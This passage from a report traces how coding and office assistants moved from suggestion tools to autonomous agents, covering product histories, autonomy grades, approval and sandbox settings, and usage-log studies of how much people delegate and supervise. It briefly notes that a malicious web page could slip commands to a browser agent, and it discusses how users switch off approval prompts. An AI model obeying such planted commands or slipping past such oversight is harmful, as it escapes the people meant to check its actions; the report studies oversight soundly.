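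Copilots should therefore last longest where checking takes a lot of work or where missed errors do a lot of harm. Fixing the negative total in the online shop is a good job for an agent, because a test shows within seconds whether the fix worked. A change to how the shop calculates sales tax suits a copilot better if the only way to check it is to work through the rules again, and a mistake might go unnoticed until an audit two years later. But if somebody writes a reliable test for the tax rules, that job becomes worth delegating too, even if the agent hasn't improved.

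## The product record: from Copilot to autonomous agents

GitHub Copilot shows the industry's move towards autonomy more clearly than any other product because it kept the same name as it went from suggesting single lines of code to working unattended. GitHub, a Microsoft company that stores code for much of the software industry, announced each step publicly.

### Copilot from 2021 to 2026

The early Copilot had almost no autonomy. The first version, which GitHub (2021) released as a technical preview in June, read the code a programmer was working on and suggested whole lines or functions as she typed. A year later, GitHub (2022) opened it to all programmers for $10 a month. In its announcement of a version for businesses, GitHub (2022) reported that Copilot was generating 27 per cent of developers' code by June 2022, and an average of 46 per cent in a later count.

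The next addition was chat, which GitHub (2023) announced in March, along with a switch to OpenAI's GPT-4 model. GitHub's *Universe 2023* (2023) announced its general release in November. A programmer could now ask in plain words why a function was failing, but she still had to run the code herself and paste any error message into the chat.

Agent mode removed that chore in February 2025. GitHub said Copilot could edit several files, propose commands for the programmer to run, read the resulting errors and fix them, and repeat this until the job was done. It could also infer necessary tasks that the programmer had not mentioned. The programmer still had the editor open in front of her while Copilot worked.

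The bigger change came in May 2025, when GitHub introduced an agent that works in the background. The programmer assigns it an issue (a written bug report or request), as she would to a colleague. The agent starts a virtual machine, copies the code, makes its changes and submits them as a pull request, a set of proposed changes for someone to review. If she leaves comments, it revises the work. She could assign it the customer's complaint about negative totals in the online shop and spend the next hour on something else. GitHub at first limited the agent to its Enterprise and Pro+ plans, but by September it was open to every paying subscriber. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent is now generally available* (2025) called it an "asynchronous, autonomous developer agent".

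In March 2026, Microsoft added a preview feature called Autopilot to its code editor, Visual Studio Code. According to GitHub (2026), agents using Autopilot approve their own actions, retry after errors and continue until the task is complete. They can also start other agents, which can start more.

### Agents from other companies

Developers were experimenting with autonomous agents before copilots had matured. AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, appeared in March 2023, the same month Microsoft announced a copilot for Word and Excel. The user typed a goal, and the model chose an action. The program carried it out, fed the result back to the model and prompted it for the next action. AutoGPT attracted enormous interest but often repeated steps without making progress.

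Commercial agents followed in 2024. Cognition, a start-up, advertised Devin as the first AI software engineer. Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer by reading screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. In January 2025, OpenAI built a similar ability into Operator, which used a web browser on a person's behalf. Google and OpenAI sold "deep research" tools, which searched the web for several minutes and wrote a report. Later in 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent for programmers. OpenAI followed with Codex and then ChatGPT agent, which combined browsing with research. By that autumn, customers could hand a whole task to products from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

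In 2026 the same companies took agents beyond programming. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork for office work in mid-January, and in March Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, which uses the same technology. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork*, the user describes an outcome, such as a less crowded calendar, and the system plans the work and does it in the background. At its Ignite conference late in the year, Microsoft (2026) reported that nearly 80 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use Cowork, though this does not show how many of their employees do. Microsoft also began offering early customers an agent called Autopilot, which can watch message channels, follow up on emails and organise a supplier review without being prompted.

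### Why agents began to work

AutoGPT had the basic design of an agent in 2023, so later changes were mainly in the models. A language model produces only text, so to let it act, developers give it a list of functions, such as "search the web" or "run this command". When the model writes a request in the right format, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Developers trained later models to write these requests reliably. They also adopted a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, for connecting models to other software.

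An agent also needs room for what it has already read and done. GPT-3 could take in about 1,500 words at a time, while some commercial models could take in more than 100,000 by 2024. An agent using one of these newer models to repair the shop's discount code could have the complaint, the relevant files and the output of a dozen test runs available at once.

The remaining obstacle was that errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will finish a 20-step task only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes 82 per cent of the time. Developers addressed this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result (by running tests, for example), and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. This improves single steps and also rewards attempts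 in which the model finds and repairs a mistake.

Such training works best where a program can check the results. GitHub recommended its background agent for "low-to-medium complexity tasks in well-tested codebases". In its documentation for Copilot's command-line tool, GitHub advises that autopilot mode suits well-defined tasks and may struggle with those that need nuanced judgement. Easy checking therefore helps agents both by making delegation worthwhile for the buyer and by giving the developer something to train on. Weyl and Lanier had argued that AI could train itself without people only on problems that someone could define precisely. That still describes the limit fairly well, but a good deal of paid programming turned out to consist of such problems.

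### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) graded agents by how much they leave for the user to do. It illustrated all five grades with the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

An *operator* does the research herself, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when she asks. A *collaborator* edits a plan with the agent, divides the work with it, and can take over its part at any time. A *consultant* comments on the plan and the findings, but the agent does most of the work and she may be unable to take over directly. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a password or permission for something consequential. An *observer* receives the finished report. She can read a log of the agent's activity, but her only control is an emergency off switch.

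Feng and colleagues graded several products, including Operator, Gemini Deep Research, Copilot's agent and Devin, based on their public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025. The grade for ChatGPT agent comes from the AI Agent Index, a survey of such products that uses the same scale. The other grades below are based on how what each product does fits the scale's definitions.

| Product | What the person does | What the system does | User's role |
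|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2021 | Writes code, accepts or rejects suggestions | Suggests the next lines | Operator |
| AutoGPT, 2023 | Sets a goal, approves steps or lets it run | Plans, acts and repeats | Approver or observer |
| Devin, 2024 | Assigns a software task, reviews the result | Plans, writes, runs and corrects code | Approver |
| Claude computer use, 2024 | Sets a task | Reads the screen, clicks and types | Depends on the product built around it |
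| Gemini Deep Research, 2024 | Adjusts a plan, reads the report | Searches the web and writes | Consultant |
| Operator, 2025 | Sets a task, can take over the browser | Browses and fills in forms | Collaborator |
| Claude Code, 2025 | Sets a task, approves edits and commands | Edits files and runs commands | Collaborator to approver |
| Copilot coding agent and Codex, 2025 | Assigns a task, reviews the changes | Works in the background on a copy of the code | Consultant |
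| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Sets a task, approves steps such as a purchase | Browses and runs code on a hosted computer | Collaborator to approver |
| Copilot Cowork, 2026 | Confirms progress, approves changes | Works across email, calendar and documents | Consultant or approver |
| Microsoft's Autopilot, 2026 | Decides what work it takes on | Follows up on work without a prompt | Approver or observer |

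The grades do not measure how much harm an agent could do. Operator could act on live websites, but it ranks below Gemini Deep Research, which only reads and writes, because Operator's user could take over. The boundaries between grades are also unclear. Feng and colleagues placed Devin and Copilot's agent a level apart, though both take a software task and return finished code.

Feng and colleagues proposed a more objective test. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds often enough. The agent's grade is the least help it needs to reach that success rate. Shneiderman had noted the lack of any such measure. But a weak agent that never asks for help would fail the early rounds and be graded less autonomous than a strong one, even though Feng and colleagues wanted to keep autonomy separate from capability.

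They insisted on that separation because a company can make even a very capable agent stop and ask before every action. Better models therefore made greater autonomy possible but not necessary. Feng and colleagues suspected that developers concentrate on automation partly because the usual benchmarks measure only what an agent completes by itself. Competition probably mattered as well, as Gwern had expected. When Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's shares had fallen by more than 14 per cent since the launch of Claude Cowork, and that the company hoped to reassure investors who feared that agents would reduce the need for traditional business software. Share prices fall for many reasons, but a company in that position has little incentive to delay releasing its own agents.

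The economists predicted that incentives would favour autonomous systems that replace human work. The announcements support the prediction about autonomy, but they cannot show whether buyers used the agents to replace employees, or whether the tax advantages of capital contributed.

### What the AI Agent Index found

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They collected 45 pieces of information on each from public documents and demonstrations, and asked the companies for corrections, but did not test how the agents behaved. They included only general-purpose agents that reached at least the collaborator level, and left out GitHub Copilot because they considered it too specialised. Because of this selection, the index cannot show whether AI products as a whole became more autonomous, but it shows how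 much control companies left to the users of agents.

The user's role varied with the type of product. Chat assistants mostly carried out one set of actions and then waited for the next message, which left the user somewhere between operator and consultant. Agents in web browsers usually made the user an approver or an observer. Users of Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity, could not easily steer it while it carried out an instruction. Agents for businesses involved the user less after the design stage. An employee set the triggers and limits by hand, but the finished agent might then start work whenever an email arrived, with nobody involved. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, required approval of its agents' actions by default, but agents with automatic triggers could run without it.

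Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four others that act autonomously. Those agents may have an undocumented stop button, but a buyer comparing products would have the same difficulty finding it. Some business platforms let a customer stop all of its agents at once but not individual ones.

The companies disclosed less about safety than about features. Of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were blank. Staufer and colleagues found no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it, although tools, memory and permissions also affect what an agent does. Casper, Bailey and colleagues had found a similar gap in the first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025).

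Safety information was also scarcest for the most autonomous agents. The share of blank safety entries was 44 per cent for chat agents, 60 per cent for browser agents and 66 per cent for business agents. ChatGPT agent, which asks for approval before a purchase, had its own safety report. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet, which had the highest autonomy in the index, although security researchers had shown that a malicious web page could slip commands to it.

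### What remains of the copilot

GitHub still offers line completion alongside chat, agent mode and the background agent, and Microsoft puts Chat and Cowork in the same window. But Microsoft's design encourages delegation. When a request in Chat looks complex, the software may recommend handing it to Cowork, and it moves the task there if the user agrees.

The copilot's practice of asking before each change also remains available as a setting. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes the choices in Visual Studio Code. By default, the agent can run common commands that only read information, but needs confirmation for risky ones such as deleting a file. The programmer can approve a command once, for the session or permanently. She can also have a second language model assess each action and refer to her only those it does not approve, or she can allow everything. Autopilot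 goes further by answering questions that would otherwise hold up the agent. In an experimental version, another model decides whether the task is finished.

Some products add a planning stage. Claude's plan mode outlines an approach before changing anything, and Copilot Cowork has checkpoints where the user can change course. A sandbox restricts which files and websites an agent's commands can reach, even if nobody is watching. Microsoft's sandbox does not cover every tool and is still in preview on most systems. Microsoft warns that its rules for approving commands automatically are "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

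People have good reason to turn approval prompts off. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), a reviewer had to approve actions nine times in one test and 13 times in another, including every check of a word count. Autopilot removed these stops. Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025) recorded a user's complaint about clicking "Continue" "like it's my full-time job". Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, replied with an experimental setting that approves everything. A year later, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a way for employers to forbid their programmers from skipping the prompts.

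In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) described approval fatigue, in which every approval prompt feels the same to users, whatever action it covers. Tired users then grant agents far more access than the agents need, and experienced users of Claude Code are more likely to approve actions automatically. Osmani thought narrower permissions would help more than extra prompts. OpenAI's Codex can instead have a separate agent review approval requests.

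Control could also loosen in stages, as an agent builds up a record. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. A programmer can switch on Autopilot on her first day, whereas this AI would gain autonomy only as its record grew. Even if physicians found no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. After 500 without a mistake, it could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

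### High control or nominal control

Copilot's background agent comes close to what Shneiderman wanted, a product high in both automation and human control. The programmer can follow its work in a log. It can change only branches (separate lines of development) that it has created, so she can discard its work. Its internet access is limited, and the project's automated build and deployment jobs will not run on its code until someone approves them. The person who assigned the task cannot approve the result, so if the project requires a review of every change, a colleague has to review this one. If she is the only programmer and never set up that rule, nobody else will review the agent's code.

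The permission settings are also consistent with a less flattering interpretation, that users have control but few exercise it. Osmani warned of users who read the agent's summary of its work instead of the work itself. Microsoft's default also has a large exception. When an agent works in a worktree, a separate working copy of the code, the editor always allows every action without asking.

That exception is easier to defend than it sounds, because a mistake confined to a copy is easy to undo. Osmani proposed judging autonomy by how quickly someone would notice a mistake, how cleanly they could reverse it and what evidence would show that the work was correct. Programmers had tests and systems for reversing changes long before agents, so they can stop approving many of an agent's actions and still keep most of their practical control. Osmani considered it normal for them to give an agent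 a bounded task while staying close enough to interrupt it.

Office work offers less protection of this kind. Microsoft's Autopilot can contact people about a supplier review by itself, and unsending a message doesn't help once the supplier has acted on it. Microsoft gives each Autopilot a named manager and a record of its actions, and IT staff can block it at any time. These controls help a company establish who was responsible and prevent the same mistake from happening again, but they do not stop the first bad message. Autopilot can check with its user before important actions, but this would stop a bad message only if the user has time to read the draft.

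Shneiderman was right that high automation and high human control can coexist, at least in software, where work is easy to inspect and reverse. Browser agents that nobody can steer are evidence that companies will also sell high automation with low control, which he warned against. Lists of features cannot show whether he was also right that designs with both high automation and high control are safer and more popular.

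### What companies took from the critics

Microsoft borrowed ideas from the critics as well as the word "copilot". When it launched its copilot for office software in 2023, it published an essay that called "augmentation" versus "substitution" a critical concept and promised augmentation. The essay quoted Brynjolfsson, who said that more powerful tools give people more power to shape the world, and Avi Goldfarb, one of the economists who had responded to him in *The Turing Transformation*. It did not mention Brynjolfsson's warnings about taxes, bargaining power or who would own the machines. UC Today's *Five Takeaways From Satya Nadella's Copilot Keynote* reports that Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also invoked Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who wanted machines to help people deal with complex problems.

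Nadella told TIME in 2023 that AI was moving from autopilot to copilot. Microsoft then used "autopilot" to mean software such as personalised news feeds, which people use without noticing. In an interview published that December, Nadella used the contrast to describe a design choice, saying Microsoft had thought of its product "as a copilot, not as an autopilot", so that the human would be in control (Michigan Public, 2023).

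By February 2025, GitHub was extending the copilot metaphor to autonomous work. It said the name Copilot reflected a belief that AI does not replace the developer, and added that, like any good first officer, Copilot "can also fly by itself". In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a new category of agents called Autopilots, which it described as always on and autonomous, acting on the user's behalf and under the user's control. TechRadar's *'A new category of agents'* (2026) reported that Nadella introduced the first of them himself.

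Microsoft still presents this as collaboration. In its Ignite announcement, it describes people and agents working together as the future of work and says that Copilot expands what people can do. It also introduced a tool for employers that estimates how long a task usually takes a person, what share of it Cowork performed and what that work is worth. Brynjolfsson had argued that managers favour automation partly because its savings are easy to measure, and this tool makes measuring them even easier.

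## Usage logs: how much people delegate

People may still supervise an agent that can work unattended. A programmer, for example, may prefer to talk each change through with it. The best evidence of what people do comes from AI companies' records of what users type and what the software does next. Anthropic has published the longest series, which begins with conversations from the end of 2024, before most commercial agents existed.

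### Five kinds of conversation

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For the main series, Anthropic samples conversations from Claude.ai, its chat website, and has Claude sort them into five kinds. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, define two of these as automation. In a *directive* conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a *feedback loop*, the user also hands over the task but comments on the results as they come. The other three kinds count as augmentation. In *learning*, the user asks for an explanation; in *task iteration*, the user and Claude work on something together; and in *validation*, the user asks Claude to comment on the user's own work.

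The online shop's programmer could produce all five types of interaction in a morning. She asks for a function that applies two discount codes (directive) and pastes back the error message when it fails (feedback loop). She asks why totals can go negative (learning), works out with Claude how the codes ought to combine (task iteration), then writes her own version and asks whether it is right (validation). A feedback loop and task iteration are hard to tell apart because both take several exchanges. The difference is whether she adds ideas or only reports what happened.

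None of this measures autonomy. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation but leaves Claude very little to decide.

### The chat series

In Anthropic's first report, in February 2025, augmentation led automation by 57 per cent to 43. By August, directive conversations had risen from 27 to 39 per cent of the total, and automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. The next edition showed directive conversations down to 32 per cent in November, with augmentation ahead again.

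| Report | Conversations from | Augmentation | Automation | Automation in business traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 to January 2025 | 57% (later restated as 56%) | 43% (later restated as 41%) | Not covered |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 52% | 45% | About 75% |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | Slightly higher | Little changed or lower | Sharply lower |

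The restated figures and the later ones leave a few per cent of conversations in neither category.

Appel and colleagues suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, had encouraged people to work with Claude in November instead of handing tasks over. They still thought the longer trend was towards automation, because its 45 per cent share in November was higher than at the start of the year.

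Business traffic looks quite different. It comes through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to Claude without anyone typing. Unsurprisingly, about three-quarters of these requests counted as automation in 2025. The sharp fall in that share in February 2026 is harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported it in the same edition that described coding as moving from chat to more automated work through the API. Claude Code had by then become a large part of the sampled traffic, and it splits one job into many small requests. A request from the middle of a job may look like part of a discussion, even if the user gave one instruction and left. If so, wider use of this agent would have made automation appear to fall.

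### Why the figures are hard to compare

Anthropic has changed the model that classifies the conversations, and the choice of model affects the results. When Appel and colleagues reclassified the August 2025 conversations with the older model, automation came out at 45 per cent instead of 49, and would probably not have overtaken augmentation. Directive use still rose, so some of the change in use was real. Automation then fell four points between August and November, but Anthropic had switched models again in between, which could explain a drop of that size. The seven-point fall in directive conversations is harder to attribute to the switch.

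The users changed as well. Coursework fell from 19 per cent of chat conversations in November to 12 per cent in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent. Each sample covers a single week, so a change in who is using Claude that week can shift the split between augmentation and automation even if nobody changes their habits.

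The largest problem with the chat data is that heavy users have been leaving chat for agents. Suppose a programmer holds ten chats a week about her code, six of them directive, and then moves those six jobs to Claude Code. The chat record of her work goes from 60 per cent automated to zero, although she delegates as much as before. The chat data can also miss a real increase in delegation. If she used to discuss her code in chat and now delegates it to Claude Code, she has switched from augmentation to automation, but the chat series only loses some augmented conversations. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 per cent in chat and rose by 14 per cent in the API. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which kind of conversation left, so the chat series is a poor guide to delegation overall. It does show that about half of chat use is still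 collaborative.

In the March 2026 report, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier iterated more and delegated less than newer users, although Anthropic had earlier guessed that sophisticated users would automate more. Their conversations were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed, after allowing for the task, the model and the country. Experienced users may have learned that collaboration gets better results, or they may still delegate, but do it in Claude Code and keep chat for the work they want to discuss. People who got little out of Claude will also have stopped using it, which makes the long-standing users look more successful.

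### The same blog post in two products

The June 2026 edition compares chat and Claude Cowork with Claude Code more directly. Anthropic grouped conversations by what they produced, such as a website or a translation, and scored from 1 to 5 how much each left to Claude's judgement. Producing a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code, although people were asking for much the same thing.

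Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and by an average of 0.37 points across all conversations. About two-thirds of that gap came from people handing over more of the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. Better models explain only some of the gap, since Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-range models. This fits Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy depends on design as well as capability. But users choose their product, and someone who wants a blog post without discussing it has a reason to choose Claude Code, so the comparison cannot show how much the design itself changes behaviour.

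In chat and Cowork conversations, Claude wrote about a third more per turn on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations than on tasks from the worst-paid third, and users took about 50% more turns. Anthropic interprets this as closer to augmentation than displacement. But this is evidence about how people work with Claude on these tasks, and employers could still need fewer people to do them.

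### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, so most turns were short enough for a user to sit and wait. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. This widely quoted figure describes the most ambitious uses of the product, since only one turn in a thousand lasts longer.

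The increase was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that users were growing more trusting and more ambitious, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about a month. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of delegation because a faster model does the same work in less time.

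People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. New users let it approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

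That is plausible, but it isn't the only explanation. Experienced users may attempt harder jobs that need more correction. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people discovering that they can change this setting. Interrupting isn't always supervision, either. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users do not interrupt 91 per cent of turns, and the log of those turns looks the same whether or not they were watching closely.

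Claude Code can also stop on its own, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it, but nobody checked whether it stopped at the right moments.

The same study sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on the API. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person's involvement where there was none.

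### Who makes the decisions

Turn length is weak evidence of what the user decided. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) and 20 per cent of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

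In the discount-code repair, the programmer would decide that totals must never go below zero and that refunds must keep working. The agent would choose which function to change and how to test it. With the 2021 version of Copilot, she would have made nearly all of both kinds of decision herself. But the split counts every decision equally. If the agent decides on its own that a customer may combine any two codes, that one planning decision could cost the shop more than all the others combined.

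Claude took about ten actions and produced 2,400 words of output per prompt on average. It took about eight actions when the user kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude made most of the plans. As one would expect, users delegated more work per prompt when they also left most of the planning to Claude.

People who knew the subject got more out of each instruction. A prompt typically led to five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and to 12 actions and five times as much text when the user seemed to be an expert. Expertise here means knowledge of the problem, so an accountant who knows exactly how a set of accounts must reconcile can be an expert without being able to program. In 15 per cent of novices' sessions, the user succeeded and Claude could confirm it from evidence such as passing tests. For users at intermediate level and above, the figure was between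 28 and 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for the rest.

These differences suggest that users still contribute something, since otherwise their expertise should make no difference to the result. That matters for whether augmentation is stable. Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, value and subject matter, which rules out some simple alternative explanations. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look less expert. Most of the benefit came from being competent, and deep expertise added little more, which is less encouraging for specialists.

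### OpenAI's logs

OpenAI's data show a much sharper move to agents, at least by volume. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the company's chat assistant, ChatGPT, with Codex by counting output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. The figures below cover the four weeks to 11 June 2026.

| Users | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
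|---|---|---|
| People with individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Most people outside OpenAI were therefore still using only chat, while agents produced most of the text that businesses got from the company. A few heavy users account for the difference. The average engineer with a business account got 27 per cent of her tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88 per cent of all these engineers' tokens combined. Agents also produce a lot of text that nobody asked to read while they work. Token counts are better evidence of how much computing agents use than of how much work people delegate.

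Codex and ChatGPT overlap in their use of outside tools. About 40 per cent of Codex turns used none, and 22 per cent of ChatGPT turns used one. Still, people seem to want different things from the two products. Earlier research on ChatGPT found that nearly half of all prompts asked for information or advice, whereas Codex users mostly ask it to make, repair or check something.

Users also make larger requests. An AI model estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request from a small sample of individual Codex users. The share of users who made at least one request in the month estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent in May 2026. This share would rise even if the typical request stayed the same size, as long as users made more requests, because each one is another chance to make a large request. But if every request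 were equally likely to be large, users would have had to make about 14 times as many to produce the whole increase. It is more likely that many of them became more ambitious. They usually make the large request at the start of a session and smaller corrections afterwards, as a person does when delegating to a colleague.

Few people outside OpenAI manage teams of agents. In the week that Johnston and colleagues examined, about two-thirds of business and individual users never had two Codex agents running at once. At OpenAI, only 11 per cent of users kept to one at a time, and nearly 29 per cent had five or more running at some point. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use, training and encouragement from their employer, so their usage may show where other companies are heading, or it may be particular to an AI company. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* also found a widening gap among the company's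 customers. By June, the top tenth of firms by usage generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

Codex users can save instructions, which OpenAI calls skills, for the agent to follow whenever a recurring job comes up. A count of prompts barely captures this kind of human steering. The share of weekly users who invoked a skill rose from 5 per cent in March to 27 per cent in June. Some skills come with the product, but others contain a team's own rules for writing a report or analysing data, so a short prompt may draw on a good deal of earlier human direction.

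The Next Web pointed out that every figure in OpenAI's paper comes from a company with a financial interest in the product. The same is true of Anthropic's reports. Both companies gain if customers believe that everyone else is already delegating.

### An independent sample of programmers

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University built *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 sessions that does not depend on a vendor's logs. The sessions come from programmers who work on public projects and chose to record their use of coding agents. The recordings link each session to the code the programmer finally saved to the project and show who wrote each line. About 69 per cent of the data comes from Claude Code.

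In 41 per cent of sessions, agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the saved code, a pattern the researchers call vibe coding. In 25 per cent, people wrote all the saved code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code or finding faults. People and agents shared the writing in the remaining third. Vibe coding grew from under 20 per cent of sessions in February 2026 to over 50 per cent within about eight months. The volunteers are early adopters. Their number also grew quickly, so newcomers with different habits may account for part of the rise.

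The data support Anthropic on some points. The median Claude Code turn was even shorter, at about 20 seconds, the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, and users interrupted in 4.5 per cent of turns. But the data conflict with Anthropic's account of an agent that often stops to consult, because Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of these turns, less often than users interrupted it.

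After about 46 per cent of prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did this as often in vibe coding as in shared work. They kept only 59 per cent of the code that agents wrote, though the figure rose to 65 per cent in vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had done better work in those sessions or the users had checked it less carefully.

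The security of the saved code is more worrying. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines in vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 in shared work and 0.12 where people wrote everything. Shared sessions were the cheapest, at a median of $0.92 per hundred saved lines against $2.71 for vibe coding. These results give some support to the critics' view that people and AI do better together. But the comparison is not a fair test, because programmers chose how to work. They may vibe-code throwaway prototypes, where security hardly matters, or jobs in which each line takes more effort.

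### What the logs miss

A model produced most of the labels in these studies, including the split between planning and execution. Anthropic checked some of them against automatic records. For example, over 90 per cent of the sessions that Claude labelled as writing or changing code did show changed code. This is good evidence that the labels identify the subject of a session, but much weaker evidence that they identify who made a decision in it. On the harder labels, Anthropic reported that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model in the majority of sessions, which is a weak standard. The Stanford researchers also relied on models, but first tested them against human experts' labels.

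The study of 400,000 sessions covered only interactive use. Anthropic acknowledged that this left out a substantial share of activity, in which software starts Claude Code without anyone present. OpenAI's figures on running time also exclude batch jobs. Such automated work is the most fully delegated, so excluding it makes people look more involved than they are.

Company logs can also make people look less involved than they are, because the logs usually stop when the agent hands over its work. If a programmer's colleague spends an hour reviewing the agent's change the next morning, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will see it. An API customer may have staff checking every document before it goes out. One error overstates people's involvement and the other understates it, and there is no good estimate of the size of either.

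### Whether control has moved or weakened

Anthropic argues that users are keeping control but now exercise it much as a manager does, by setting the goal, letting the agent work and dealing with exceptions. If so, agents could combine high automation with high human control, as Shneiderman wanted. Baumann and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding from their data that "autonomy is outpacing oversight".

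The evidence on goals favours Anthropic. People make most of the planning decisions, and knowing the subject helps them get a better result. Even in vibe-coding sessions, the most common kind of user in the Stanford data kept a steady aim and corrected the agent in detail.

Users can deal only with the exceptions they notice. Programmers who vibe-coded pushed back as often as the others, yet their code contained about three times as many security weaknesses per line as code written jointly with the agent. Users complain immediately about a button that does nothing, but a flaw that lets a stranger read private files can go unnoticed for years because everything appears to work. The lower rate of human involvement in complex tasks also suggests that users overlook exceptions, since faults are easiest to miss in those tasks.

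Agents also produce too much text for users to read in full. At 240 words a minute, reading the average output from one Claude Code prompt would take ten minutes, and a typical session has about four prompts. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Users therefore have to choose what to look at, and the logs do not record whether they choose well.

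Anthropic concluded from its study that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The claim about friction is well supported, since many experienced users turn the approval prompts off. To support the claim about safety, Anthropic would need to compare how many harmful actions people catch with the prompts on and how many they catch by watching and interrupting. Its logs record the interruptions but not the mistakes that nobody noticed. To measure those, someone would have to plant known faults in an agent's work and count how many get past users under each arrangement.

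## Controlled experiments: do people and AI work better together?

Usage logs show what people and AI did together, but not how well either would have done alone. An experiment can measure this by giving the same task to people, to an AI, and to people who use the AI. If people do better with the AI than without it, the AI is useful to them. An employer deciding whether to keep people in the task also needs to compare people using the AI with the AI alone.

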